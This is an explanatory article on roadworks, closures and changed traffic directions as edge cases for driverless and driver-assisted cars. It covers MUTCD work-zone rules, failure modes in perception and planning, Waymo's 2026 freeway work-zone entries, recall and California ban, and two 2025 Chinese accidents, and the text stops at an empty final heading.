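# Roadworks, Changing Traffic Directions and Road Closures as Edge Cases for Autonomous Driving

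## How roadworks change the rules of the road and how driverless cars follow them

A work zone is a stretch of road where construction, maintenance or utility work changes how traffic may move. Under what road engineers call temporary traffic control, signs, cones, barriers, arrow boards and people replace the normal rules for a few hours or as long as a year. Engineers train driverless cars mostly on ordinary traffic, and many of these cars carry a map made before the work began. Roadworks, closures and changes of traffic direction are therefore among the standard edge cases of autonomous driving, meaning situations near or beyond the limit of what the designers prepared for.

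On a city street with two lanes each way and a 35 mph limit, a crew might close the right-hand lane with a slanting row of cones. An arrow board behind the cones displays a left-pointing arrow made of lamps. The old white lines still run straight ahead into the closed lane. A worker behind the first cones holds up a paddle with its red STOP face towards the traffic, because a truck is about to back out of the site. A driver would go straight on by following the lines, move left by following the cones and arrow, and stop by following the paddle.

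### Which instruction wins

At roadworks, a flagger's paddle takes priority over cones and arrow boards, which take priority over painted lane markings. In the United States, this order comes partly from state traffic law and partly from the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) national standard for signs, signals and markings. The current version is FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1, December 2025* (2025). According to the Federal Register (2026), the revision makes only minor technical and editorial corrections to the December 2023 edition.

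A flagger directs traffic at a work zone, usually with a STOP/SLOW paddle and hand signals. Flaggers get their authority from state law. The Washington State Legislature's *Obedience to police officers, flaggers, or firefighters* makes it a misdemeanour to wilfully disobey a lawful direction from an authorised flagger or a police officer. Florida Statutes' *Obedience to and required traffic control devices* (2025) requires drivers to obey traffic control devices unless a police officer directs otherwise. New York law, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a flagperson as someone whom a public body, a utility or one of their contractors has assigned to control traffic. An approaching driver cannot see that assignment and has to infer it from the person's vest, paddle and position.

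Temporary devices take precedence over permanent ones. Part 6 of the manual, FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), requires crews to remove or cover permanent regulatory signs that conflict with the temporary rules. Its rules for painted markings are looser. On long jobs, crews should remove markings that no longer apply, and covering the old line with black paint does not count as removal. On short jobs, the old lines may stay if other devices emphasise the right path. Where markings cannot show a clear path, crews must use warning signs and cones to show it. The conflict between paint and cones in the street described above is therefore lawful and ordinary.

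A traffic signal rarely conflicts with a row of cones, because the signal controls when vehicles go and the cones mark where. A signal can conflict with a person directing traffic, and the person's directions then take priority. This makes practical sense because more recent instructions better reflect current conditions. The lane lines may have been painted years ago, the cones were set out that morning, and the flagger turned the paddle a second ago with the truck in view.

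### The layout of a work zone

Part 6 divides a typical zone into four areas. The first is the advance warning area, where signs warn drivers of what lies ahead. On a city street, the distance in feet from the nearest sign to the works should be four to eight times the speed limit in miles per hour, or 140 to 280 feet at 35 mph. On a freeway, the signs should start half a mile or more before the works, because drivers there are used to uninterrupted flow.

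The transition area comes next. It moves traffic out of its normal path, usually with a taper, which is a slanting line of cones or drums. For a lane that ends, the manual gives the taper's minimum length in feet as WS²/60 at 40 mph or less and WS at 45 mph or more, where W is the sideways shift in feet and S is the speed in miles per hour. Closing a 12-foot lane therefore takes at least 245 feet on a city street at 35 mph and 780 feet on a freeway at 65 mph. The gap between cones in feet should be no more than the speed limit in miles per hour, so eight cones are enough for the street and thirteen for the freeway.

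The activity area comes next and contains the work space for the crew, the traffic space for vehicles, and often a buffer space. Crews should keep the buffer space free of equipment and material so that a stray vehicle has room to recover. Traffic returns to its normal path in the termination area, and the zone ends at the last device or at an END ROAD WORK sign.

At 65 mph, the cones may stand 65 feet apart in the taper and 130 feet apart along the straight part of the closure, so a car fits through any of the gaps. Beyond them may lie a buffer of 645 feet, the manual's stopping distance for that speed. The buffer is smooth, empty lane that a car could physically drive on, so a driverless car has to understand that the cones mean the lane is closed.

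The manual also assumes a human reader. It tells engineers to plan for drivers who slow down only if they clearly see a need to, and it calls "proper judgment" the key factor in safety. It provides 54 typical layouts but says they do not cover every situation, and it advises engineers to adapt them to the site.

### How human drivers fare

People do not always exercise that judgment. FHWA's *2026 National Work Zone Awareness Week* (2026), a fact sheet based on the national register of fatal crashes, reports 850 deaths in US work zones in 2024, the latest year with figures, down from 905 in 2023. About four in five of those killed (673) were drivers or passengers, and 169 were on foot or on bicycles. Speeding was a factor in 34 percent of the fatal crashes, and 22 percent involved a rear-end collision. More than half happened at night.

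This count is the human baseline for the cases that follow, but it is not a rate. A fair comparison with a driverless fleet would need the miles that human drivers and the fleet each travel through work zones. The Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse's *Work Zone Data* also cautions that nobody knows how many of the workers killed on foot were struck by motorists and how many by construction vehicles.

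### From sensor to steering wheel

Two kinds of product are called self-driving. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, without relying on a human to take over immediately. A driver-assistance system, which engineers call level 2 when it both steers and controls speed, requires a human to supervise and stay ready to take over. That person must notice if the system misses the cones at roadworks, whereas a vehicle with an automated driving system may have no one in the driver's seat.

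Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it to drive in. A company can leave freeway work zones out of that domain, but the vehicle must still recognise a work zone early enough to keep out of it.

Designs differ, but most systems run through roughly the same steps many times a second, and a temporary change can upset each of them.

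A driverless car first detects roadworks with its sensors, which include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A cone on a freeway must be at least 28 inches tall. A car needs 645 feet to stop from 65 mph, and at that distance a 28-inch cone takes up about a fifth of a degree of the view, less than half the apparent width of the full moon. A truck ahead can hide the cone, low sun can wash it out, and wind can knock it over.

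The vehicle then compares what it senses with its HD map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signals and rules, to work out exactly where it is and which rules apply. In a work zone the map is wrong about the lanes but may still be right about the kerbs and buildings. A mismatch is useful evidence that something has changed, if the software does not treat it as sensor noise.

Perception is the software that turns sensor data into objects, lanes and free space. In the street above, it may classify the old paint as a valid lane, the eight cones as eight small obstacles with open road between them, and the flagger as another pedestrian. Dehman and Farooq (2021), in *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?*, described the sudden and complex change of road geometry as a challenge to many navigation functions. They searched a database of more than 1.25 million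 transport research records for work on connected automated vehicles at work zones and found only twelve.

Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next. It relies on regularities, such as cars keeping to their lanes and trucks driving forwards. Around roadworks, however, cars follow cones across the centre line, trucks reverse into traffic, and workers walk in the carriageway.

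The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. A common design scores many candidate paths, with penalties for coming close to obstacles, crossing lines, braking hard or making no progress, and picks the path with the lowest total. If the cones lead across a solid line, the penalty for crossing it can stop the planner from following them. The planner may also drive between two cones when a truck is close behind, because the penalty for braking hard can exceed the penalty for leaving the coned route. This can happen even when perception has labelled every cone correctly.

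When the system cannot continue, it may try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, for example at the side of the road. It may also request remote assistance from staff who respond to its queries or suggest a path, while the vehicle still does the driving. Roadworks make both harder. The shoulder may be part of the site, and a car that stops in the only open lane blocks everyone behind it, including any truck trying to leave the site.

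Some developers now merge several of these steps in one neural network. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can describe a scene and answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model also outputs a driving path or controls. Researchers test such models in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the model's predicted path with a recorded one, without letting the model drive. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect what happens next. Only a closed-loop test can show what a model does after it strays to the wrong side of the cones, because the recorded human driver never went there.

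Road agencies could make the task easier by making work zones more uniform. Part 5 of the MUTCD covers automated vehicles, and California's edition, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), includes guidance for agencies that want to accommodate these vehicles in temporary traffic control. The guidance is only advisory, and the Texas edition, TxDOT's *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2025), states that agencies need not apply these provisions. For now, automated vehicles have to handle layouts designed for human drivers.

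### The long tail

Large fleets can meet even rare, strange layouts often, which makes failures on them harder for a company to accept. If a particular layout turns up once in 100,000 trips, someone who makes three trips a day would meet it about once in ninety years. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week would meet it five times a week on average, and if the trips are independent, fewer than one week in a hundred would pass without it.

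Half a million is not far from present traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, the same layout would come up three or four times a week in California alone.

Roadworks also produce many such layouts. Engineers use the term "long tail" for situations that are each rare but so numerous that a fleet often meets one of them. If a thousand different layouts each occur once in 100,000 trips, the fleet with half a million weekly trips meets one of them 5,000 times a week. Finding each layout by driving is slow, because a developer needs about 300,000 trips to have a 95 percent chance of meeting a given layout at least once, and by then crews have set out new ones.

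### Four places where a failure can lie

An incident such as Waymo's cars entering freeway work zones in 2026 can result from a failure in any of four places, each of which needs a different fix. Saying only that the car "failed to handle construction" doesn't identify where the failure was.

1. The cue was not sensed. It was there at the site, but it never reached the sensor data in time. A parked van hid the flagger, or glare blanked out the paddle.
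2. The cue was sensed but not recognised. The cones or the paddle are in the data, but the software missed them or missed their meaning. Eight cones labelled as eight obstacles, with no closed lane inferred from them, belong here.
3. The cue was recognised but outweighed by another goal. The system registered the lane as closed and entered it anyway, to avoid hard braking, say, or to keep to its route.
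4. The scene did not contain the information needed. Nothing visible from the road would have settled the matter, however good the sensors. A reversible lane, whose permitted direction changes by the time of day or by signal, can look the same at noon as at five o'clock if no sign gives the hours.

An investigator can use the vehicle's logs to work out why it failed to follow a cue at roadworks. If the raw data contain no trace of the cue, the investigator next checks whether it was at the site at all. If the data do contain it, the perception output shows whether the software understood it, and the planner's scores show what outweighed it. Better sensors or a slower approach help if the sensors missed the cue. More training data, or a model that reasons better, may help if the software didn't recognise it. If another goal outweighed the cue, the planner's priorities need to change. If the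 information was missing from the scene, it has to come from outside, through a closure feed or a remote worker.

Real cases can involve both recognition and weighing. For example, the perception system may estimate a 60 percent chance that a lane is closed, and the planner may then discount the warning because it is so weak.

It is harder to tell whether a driver failed to recognise a cue or the information was missing, because the answer depends on how much the driver can infer. Suppose a street is closed and no sign at the corner marks the closure, but three cars in a row have turned round and come back. For a driver who knows why people do that, the scene contains the information. This inference uses world knowledge, which is general knowledge of how people, work and institutions behave, applied to a scene that fits no learned pattern. Researchers disagree about how much world knowledge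 a driverless car needs.

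## Waymo's entries into freeway work zones, the recall and the California ban

In April and May 2026, at least 13 of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into freeway work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled their software and returned to freeways in the summer with a new version. In November, three more cars entered a closure south of San Francisco, and California barred the company from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The public record of this case is unusually detailed because Waymo had to describe the defect in a federal filing and the November events then tested the repair.

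### Earlier trouble at closures

On the evening of 16 April 2024, seven Waymo cars returning to their depot in San Francisco came to a closed road. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the only way round was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet have permission to drive without a human. The cars pulled away from the closure, stopped and blocked other drivers, and a Waymo roadside team took up to half an hour to clear the street. In June 2024, police in Phoenix pulled over a Waymo that had driven into the oncoming lane near roadworks, and the company blamed inconsistent construction signs.

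Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that the cars generally drive at up to the posted limit, often 65 mph, and use lidar, radar and 29 cameras. Stopping is a much more dangerous fallback at that speed than on a city street, because a driver behind may hit the stopped car. The planning software should therefore brake hard on a freeway only for a strong reason.

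### Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026

The main record of the spring events is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Manufacturers write these reports, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes them. Waymo submitted this one on 17 June and an amended version on 2 July.

The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Each time, a Waymo car failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign, drove past it and entered a freeway work zone. The closures had all been planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had operational measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. Such measures can work even if the cars read signs no better than before, because Waymo can route them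 away from closed ramps.

Four weeks later, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area entered active freeway work zones in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked the adjacent lane as closed.

Elliot Slade described his Waymo ride on Highway 101 in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). About five minutes into the trip, the car reached the works and tried to merge into other lanes. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," he said. The car went through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop, until the taxi left the work zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. According to Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Slade posted about the ride on 19 May, so it was probably one of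 the seven. His account suggests that the car treated the lane beyond the cones as an ordinary open road, though a passenger can't tell what the software had detected.

The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The pause came a day after Waymo suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and trouble with flooded roads.

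ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 entries, which matches the six in Phoenix plus the seven in the Bay Area. The number may be higher, because Waymo wrote that its committee had considered "these and other events" without describing the others.

### Recognition, priorities or both

Waymo said its software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both. In the first case, the software would have failed to weigh the cues of a construction zone properly, even if it recognised them.

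Much of the public discussion covered the software's failure to recognise closures but not its priorities. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opened with software that repeatedly failed to recognise closures. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also does not mention priorities. That omission matters because better recognition alone would not correct a wrong priority.

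Waymo's account suggests that its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise closure signs that were present. A sensing failure is still possible, since a truck can hide a sign from the cameras, but it would be surprising for this to happen to five cars in one day unless they all passed the same badly placed sign. The signs already provided the necessary information, so advance notice of the closures would have given the cars a second chance to respond to it correctly.

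The Bay Area events are harder to classify. Waymo said the cars crossed into the closed lane from the lane beside it. A human driver might do this to avoid a queue that stops suddenly or a truck that drifts over the line. Waymo did not name the hazards its cars were avoiding.

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two failures can combine. Suppose that a planner compares two options:

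- Staying in the open lane means braking hard behind a queue, which the planner scores as a cost of 7.
- Crossing the cones costs 10 if the next lane is really closed and nothing if it is open. If perception puts the chance of a closure at 60 percent, the expected cost is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The car drives between the cones because the expected penalty for crossing, 6, is lower than the penalty for staying where it is, 7. Engineers could prevent this by improving recognition. If the estimated chance of a closure rises to 90 percent, the expected penalty for crossing rises to 9 and the car stays where it is. They could also leave recognition unchanged and raise the penalty for entering a closed lane from 10 to 15, which again gives 9. The same event can therefore be described as weak recognition, a wrong priority or both, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or".

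Either repair alone can fail in worse traffic. If a truck is close behind and hard braking carries a penalty of 12, a car with only one repair still drives through the cones. With both, the penalty for crossing is 13.5 and the car stays out, but it would still cross to avoid a hazard with a penalty of 14. A car could pass hundreds of work zones correctly and enter the next one because of the traffic around it.

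A car may need to swerve through cones into the empty buffer space to avoid a skidding truck, so an absolute ban on crossing them would remove this problem but create another. Driving on at speed once inside is hard to defend, and it is also part of the defect as Waymo defined it.

### The recall and the remedy

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. The recall covers the 3,871 units of the company's fifth-generation automated driving system that are capable of driverless freeway operation, which were produced between 17 March 2022 and 19 May 2026. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The remedy was a software update with some changes to operations, and Waymo owns the whole fleet, so nobody had to take a car to a dealer.

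The June filing contained only a general description of that remedy. In the amended NHTSA report, Waymo listed six changes.

| Change | What it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | A cue that the software senses but does not recognise |
| More appropriate priority for work zones over other freeway hazards | A cue that another goal outweighs |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | The danger after a wrong entry |
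| Better response to authorised emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | Conduct after a wrong entry |
| Operational changes to identify planned work zones and reduce the chance of entering them | Information that the car does not get from the scene |
| More capability for remote assistance if a car enters a freeway work zone | Getting out after a wrong entry |

The first two changes correspond to the two halves of the defect statement. The fifth addresses the Phoenix events, where the closures were planned. None of the six changes involves the sensors, so Waymo apparently judged that its cars had the data they needed.

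The third and fourth changes would have made a difference to a ride like Slade's, in which the car accelerated past the cones and kept going with a patrol car behind it. Slowing down is useful because a car can do it before it is certain there is a work zone. If it estimates the chance at 30 percent, it has little reason to stop on a freeway, but it can slow down with only a modest downside while it gathers more evidence.

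However, both safeguards depend on the car detecting that it may be in a work zone, and failure to recognise work zones was part of the original defect. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would not be prompted to slow down and, by Waymo's wording, would not get the improved response to police vehicles either.

### Two dates for the return to freeways

Waymo stated in the amended filing that it began updating its cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), public freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon". Riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval.

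Both dates can be correct, because Waymo can operate on freeways without carrying the public. A few weeks of driving with empty cars or employees would be a sensible step before readmitting passengers. This is an inference, since the company did not state who was on board from 25 June, but it fits the word "began" in the filing and the gradual return in July.

In a smaller mismatch, the regulator's letter of 17 June described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo later said that installation had started on 16 June. The letter dates Waymo's report to 12 June, so it probably describes the situation on that day.

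When public rides resumed, Waymo credited software updates that included "advanced scene recognition" and routing changes, Barmann reported. NHTSA still requires eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones.

### Three cars on US 101 and a police blockade on I-280

On 5 November, 14 weeks after the public return, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) takes the date from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. If the three cars were among those recalled, they were running the repaired software or a later version.

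The next day, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, with officers slowing and holding traffic behind their patrol cars while a crew cleared debris from the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes what happened, based on a passenger's video and the Highway Patrol's account. A driverless Waymo came up to the stopped line near John Daly Boulevard, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo moved back among the waiting cars.

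Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, described video from the scene more harshly. In her account, the Waymo sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point switched on its turn signal.

The turn signal and the hesitation make a pure sensing failure unlikely. The car responded to the vehicles in front of it and seems to have planned a lane change around them, but it missed, or gave too little weight to, what their arrangement meant. Drivers normally overtake slow vehicles when the lane beside them is open. When the slow vehicles are patrol cars and everyone else is waiting behind them, a driver can infer that the road ahead is being kept clear deliberately, even without a cone or a sign.

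Two parts of the June remedy would have helped little here. A list of planned closures would not include this traffic break, because officers can start one without notice. The Highway Patrol had not been in contact with Waymo about it, before or afterwards. Waymo had said that its improved response to emergency vehicles applies when a car detects that it may be in a work zone, and a freeway with debris but no construction equipment may not meet that condition.

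### California's order

The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order bars the company from commercial service and driverless testing on all California freeways, but not on surface streets. State rules in force since July allow the DMV to limit where and how a fleet drives.

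DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained the department's reasoning in a statement to KQED, published in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department considered the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment present. He added that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May. The I-280 incident also contributed to the decision.

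The stated hazard concerns work zones, but to have the restriction lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will review the company's corrective measures and keep the restriction in place if it finds remaining deficiencies. Waymo could make this easier by narrowing that domain, for example by avoiding freeways on nights with planned works, but that would not help with traffic breaks, which can happen on any freeway at any hour.

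Under the order, Waymo must also persuade the DMV that its cars are ready before they return to freeways. In the summer, Waymo chose the remedy, installed it and resumed freeway driving within days, while the federal regulator recorded these steps. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* reports that Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, considered this a firmer approach than regulators have usually taken with the industry.

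Waymo went beyond the order and pulled its cars off freeways nationwide the same day, company spokesman Chris Pappas told reporters. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

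In its statement, Waymo referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101 but did not mention I-280. It stressed that there had been no injuries or collisions and promised to work with state officials on returning to freeways. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with seven entries on one day in May and three on one day in November.

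The DMV has given no timetable for lifting the restriction, and it was still in force on 19 November. The November events do not seem to have led to a new federal recall or investigation so far. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress that would require companies to communicate better with first responders and local officials during emergencies.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

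Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in both versions of the federal form, so the defect statement is the closest thing to a public explanation. The statement covers all seven Bay Area cars together, so outsiders cannot tell how many failed to recognise the work zone and how many recognised it but entered anyway.

Other gaps make the danger hard to judge. Waymo did not give the places or times of the 13 events, the cars' speeds, how long they stayed inside the work zones, how close they came to workers or how many carried passengers. It also did not explain whether its maps or routing data already contained the closures. This omission is serious for Phoenix because Waymo needs to fix its internal procedures if it had the closure schedule and failed to use it, but needs better data from the road agency if it never received the schedule.

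The filing also contains no test results for the remedy. It would be useful to know how many work zones the updated cars passed between 25 June and 29 July, how many they wrongly entered, and how often they stopped unnecessarily. Both error counts matter because a developer can reduce wrong entries by making the car stop whenever it sees a cone, and stopping on a freeway is also dangerous.

Even less is publicly known about November. The three cars on US 101 may have failed to recognise the closure, or they may have recognised it but ranked another hazard higher, as in the example where the penalty for braking hard is too high. They may also have met a layout that the update did not cover. Waymo has published neither the perception output nor the planner scores, which would distinguish these cases.

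### A low crash rate and an imminent hazard

Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's safety figures alongside the DMV's finding. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

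Waymo's figures and the DMV's finding can both be right, because the figures show how often its cars crashed across all their roads, while the DMV was judging what might happen on freeways when a crew is at work.

An overall average can hide a poor result on a small part of the driving. For example, if human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had 1,000 injury crashes, 20 of them on freeways, an 82 percent reduction would leave 180. If 40 of those were on freeways, the fleet would be far safer than humans overall but twice as dangerous on freeways. These crash counts are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is this bad. But the company has offered public freeway rides only since November 2025, with a long break, so the total may contain little evidence about freeways and even less about work zones.

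Crash statistics also leave out near misses. The 13 spring entries and the three in November apparently injured nobody, so they add nothing to Waymo's count of injury crashes. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that such entries are safe, because even if one in six led to an injury, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 16 independent entries. Workers on foot may be behind the next row of cones, and they have no reason to expect a car going 65 mph in a lane they have closed.

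Freeway speeds also make crashes more dangerous. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, noted that freeways are in principle simpler than local roads because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. But he added that it is "very hard to kill someone at 25 miles per hour" and very easy at 65, TechSpot reported. A car at 65 mph carries nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as it does at 25 mph.

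A shared software fault can also produce many errors at once. Human drivers usually judge a closure independently, but Waymo's cars run similar software, so a layout or traffic pattern that misleads one is likely to mislead others until the company changes the code. Shared software also means that one good update can improve thousands of cars quickly. Waymo's June update reached that many within two weeks, but it did not prevent further entries into freeway work zones.

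Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised another difficulty with the mileage figures. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by earlier versions of the system. Neither those miles nor the spring entries, which happened before Waymo repaired the software, provide much evidence about the current version. The November entries are harder to discount because they came after the repair, and the statistics, which end in June, don't cover them.

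Human drivers also go through cones, sometimes fatally, and a fleet that did so less often would be an improvement for road crews. Comparing Waymo with human drivers directly would require the number of wrong entries per thousand work zones passed, for both groups on the same freeways. Waymo would have to count the work zones its cars passed correctly as well as those they entered. Road agencies would need a similar count for human drivers, many of whose harmless entries nobody reports.

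## Two roadwork accidents in China in 2025

Waymo's known entries into freeway work zones apparently injured nobody. A year earlier, a car running on driver assistance under human supervision reached a closed stretch of expressway in eastern China at night, and all three people aboard died in the accident. Just over four months later, a driverless taxi carrying a passenger fell into a trench in Chongqing.

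### The crash near Tongling

At about 10:44 p.m. on 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province. Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) reported that the crash killed three university students. According to Xiaomi's account in the Global Times, barriers had closed the car's side of the road for construction and moved traffic to the opposite side.

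The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, which manages speed, lane changes and ramps on expressways. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver had to keep watching the road. Fortune (2025) reported that the driver had switched it on less than 20 minutes before the crash and that the car had issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel.

Xiaomi released part of the car's log on 1 April, Zhu reported in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*. The car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph). Carscoops reported that the final sequence in the company's timeline starts at 10:44:24 p.m., when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. Within a second the driver took over, then braked and steered, but the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

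Accounts of the time between the warning and the collision differ slightly. The Global Times put it at two to four seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* put the crash three seconds after the takeover, which makes the interval nearly four seconds. Xiaomi published these figures while police were still investigating, so they are company data, not an official finding.

### How far the car travelled after the warning

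At 116 km/h, a car covers 32 metres per second. If the SU7 slowed evenly from 116 to 97 km/h between the warning and the barrier, it averaged 29.6 metres per second. The distance it covered depends on the time between the two, for which Xiaomi gave a range.

The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the car had braked firmly, at 5 m/s², from the moment of the warning. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. From 116 km/h, the car would have needed 104 metres to stop.

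| Time from warning to impact | Distance covered | Average deceleration | Result of firm braking from the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 59 m | 2.6 m/s² | Impact at 76 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 89 m | 1.8 m/s² | Impact at 44 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 118 m | 1.3 m/s² | Stop 14 m before the barrier |

Whichever time is right, the car therefore slowed only mildly on average and hit the barrier with about 70 percent of its original kinetic energy. If the warning came four seconds before impact, the system could have stopped the car by braking firmly at once. If it came two seconds before, even full braking would not have stopped the car in time, because that takes about 76 metres on dry asphalt.

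Drivers need an average of about 2.3 seconds to take effective control after an alert, according to Pandayoo, which attributes the figure to research from bodies such as NHTSA and the German motoring club ADAC. It also cites Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, for simulator tests in which drivers needed 1.7 seconds just to recognise the prompt. At 116 km/h, a car travels 74 metres in 2.3 seconds. Firm braking brings the total to 178 metres, so the driver would have needed a warning about five and a half seconds before the barrier to stop in time.

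Those takeover times are second-hand, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A driver who reacted in one second and braked firmly would have needed 136 metres to stop. Only full emergency braking after one second, which takes 108 metres, could have stopped the car in time, and only if the warning came at the early end of the range. The driver in Tongling responded within a second, but that is the time to a first input. A driver who has just looked up may not yet know where the open lane is.

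Takeover time may be the wrong standard for judging the driver, because a supervising driver is supposed to act before any warning. On a US freeway, where signs start half a mile before the works, a car at 116 km/h would take 25 seconds to travel from the first sign to the closure. If the Tongling works had signs at a similar distance, an attentive driver had plenty of time to react, and the late warning was a failure of the backup to the driver's own attention. The steering wheel alerts suggest that this driver may have been relying on the system, though a person can let go of the wheel and still look ahead. To divide the responsibility, investigators would need the layout of the signs and a record of where the driver was looking.

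### The trench in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, a taxi from Apollo Go, the driverless ride service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, in south-west China. The passenger was unhurt, and residents rescued her with a ladder, according to Chinese media reports summarised in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025). The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* reported that the pit was three metres deep and in Yongchuan district, where Apollo Go had operated since June 2022.

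Witnesses told reporters that workers had dug up the road for municipal works and fenced it off with barricades and warning signs. A nearby shop owner also described barriers and signs, according to Investing.com's *Baidu’s Apollo Go robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025). It was unclear whether the taxi struck a barrier before it fell.

Baidu responded that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres in trial operations without an accident for which it was liable. The response does not explain how the car got past the barricades. The fleet's overall record, like Waymo's overall crash figures, is little evidence of safety at roadworks.

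The barriers matter because a trench is hard to see from a moving car. For a sensor two metres above the road, a trench three metres across that begins 30 metres ahead spans only about a third of a degree vertically, and only the top 20 centimetres of its far wall are visible. In a camera image, the trench can look like a shadow or a strip of new asphalt. A barrier stands well above the road, so a car can detect it much sooner.

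There are at least three ways the taxi could have reached the trench:

- It drove into the barricades and pushed them aside. In that case the sensors missed a solid object or the software failed to treat it as one.
- It drove through a gap between them. The software may then have registered each barricade but not understood that together they closed the road, as can happen with a row of cones.
- The barricades did not cover the side from which it came, or someone had moved them. The trench itself would then have been the main cue, and the site crew would share the blame.

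The witnesses' accounts make the third explanation less likely but do not rule it out, because barricades can still leave one approach open. Marks on the front of the taxi would show whether it hit something before it fell. Baidu's sensor and perception records could distinguish between the other possibilities. The company would also need to say whether its map still showed an open street there and whether remote staff had suggested a path.

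### A late warning and no warning

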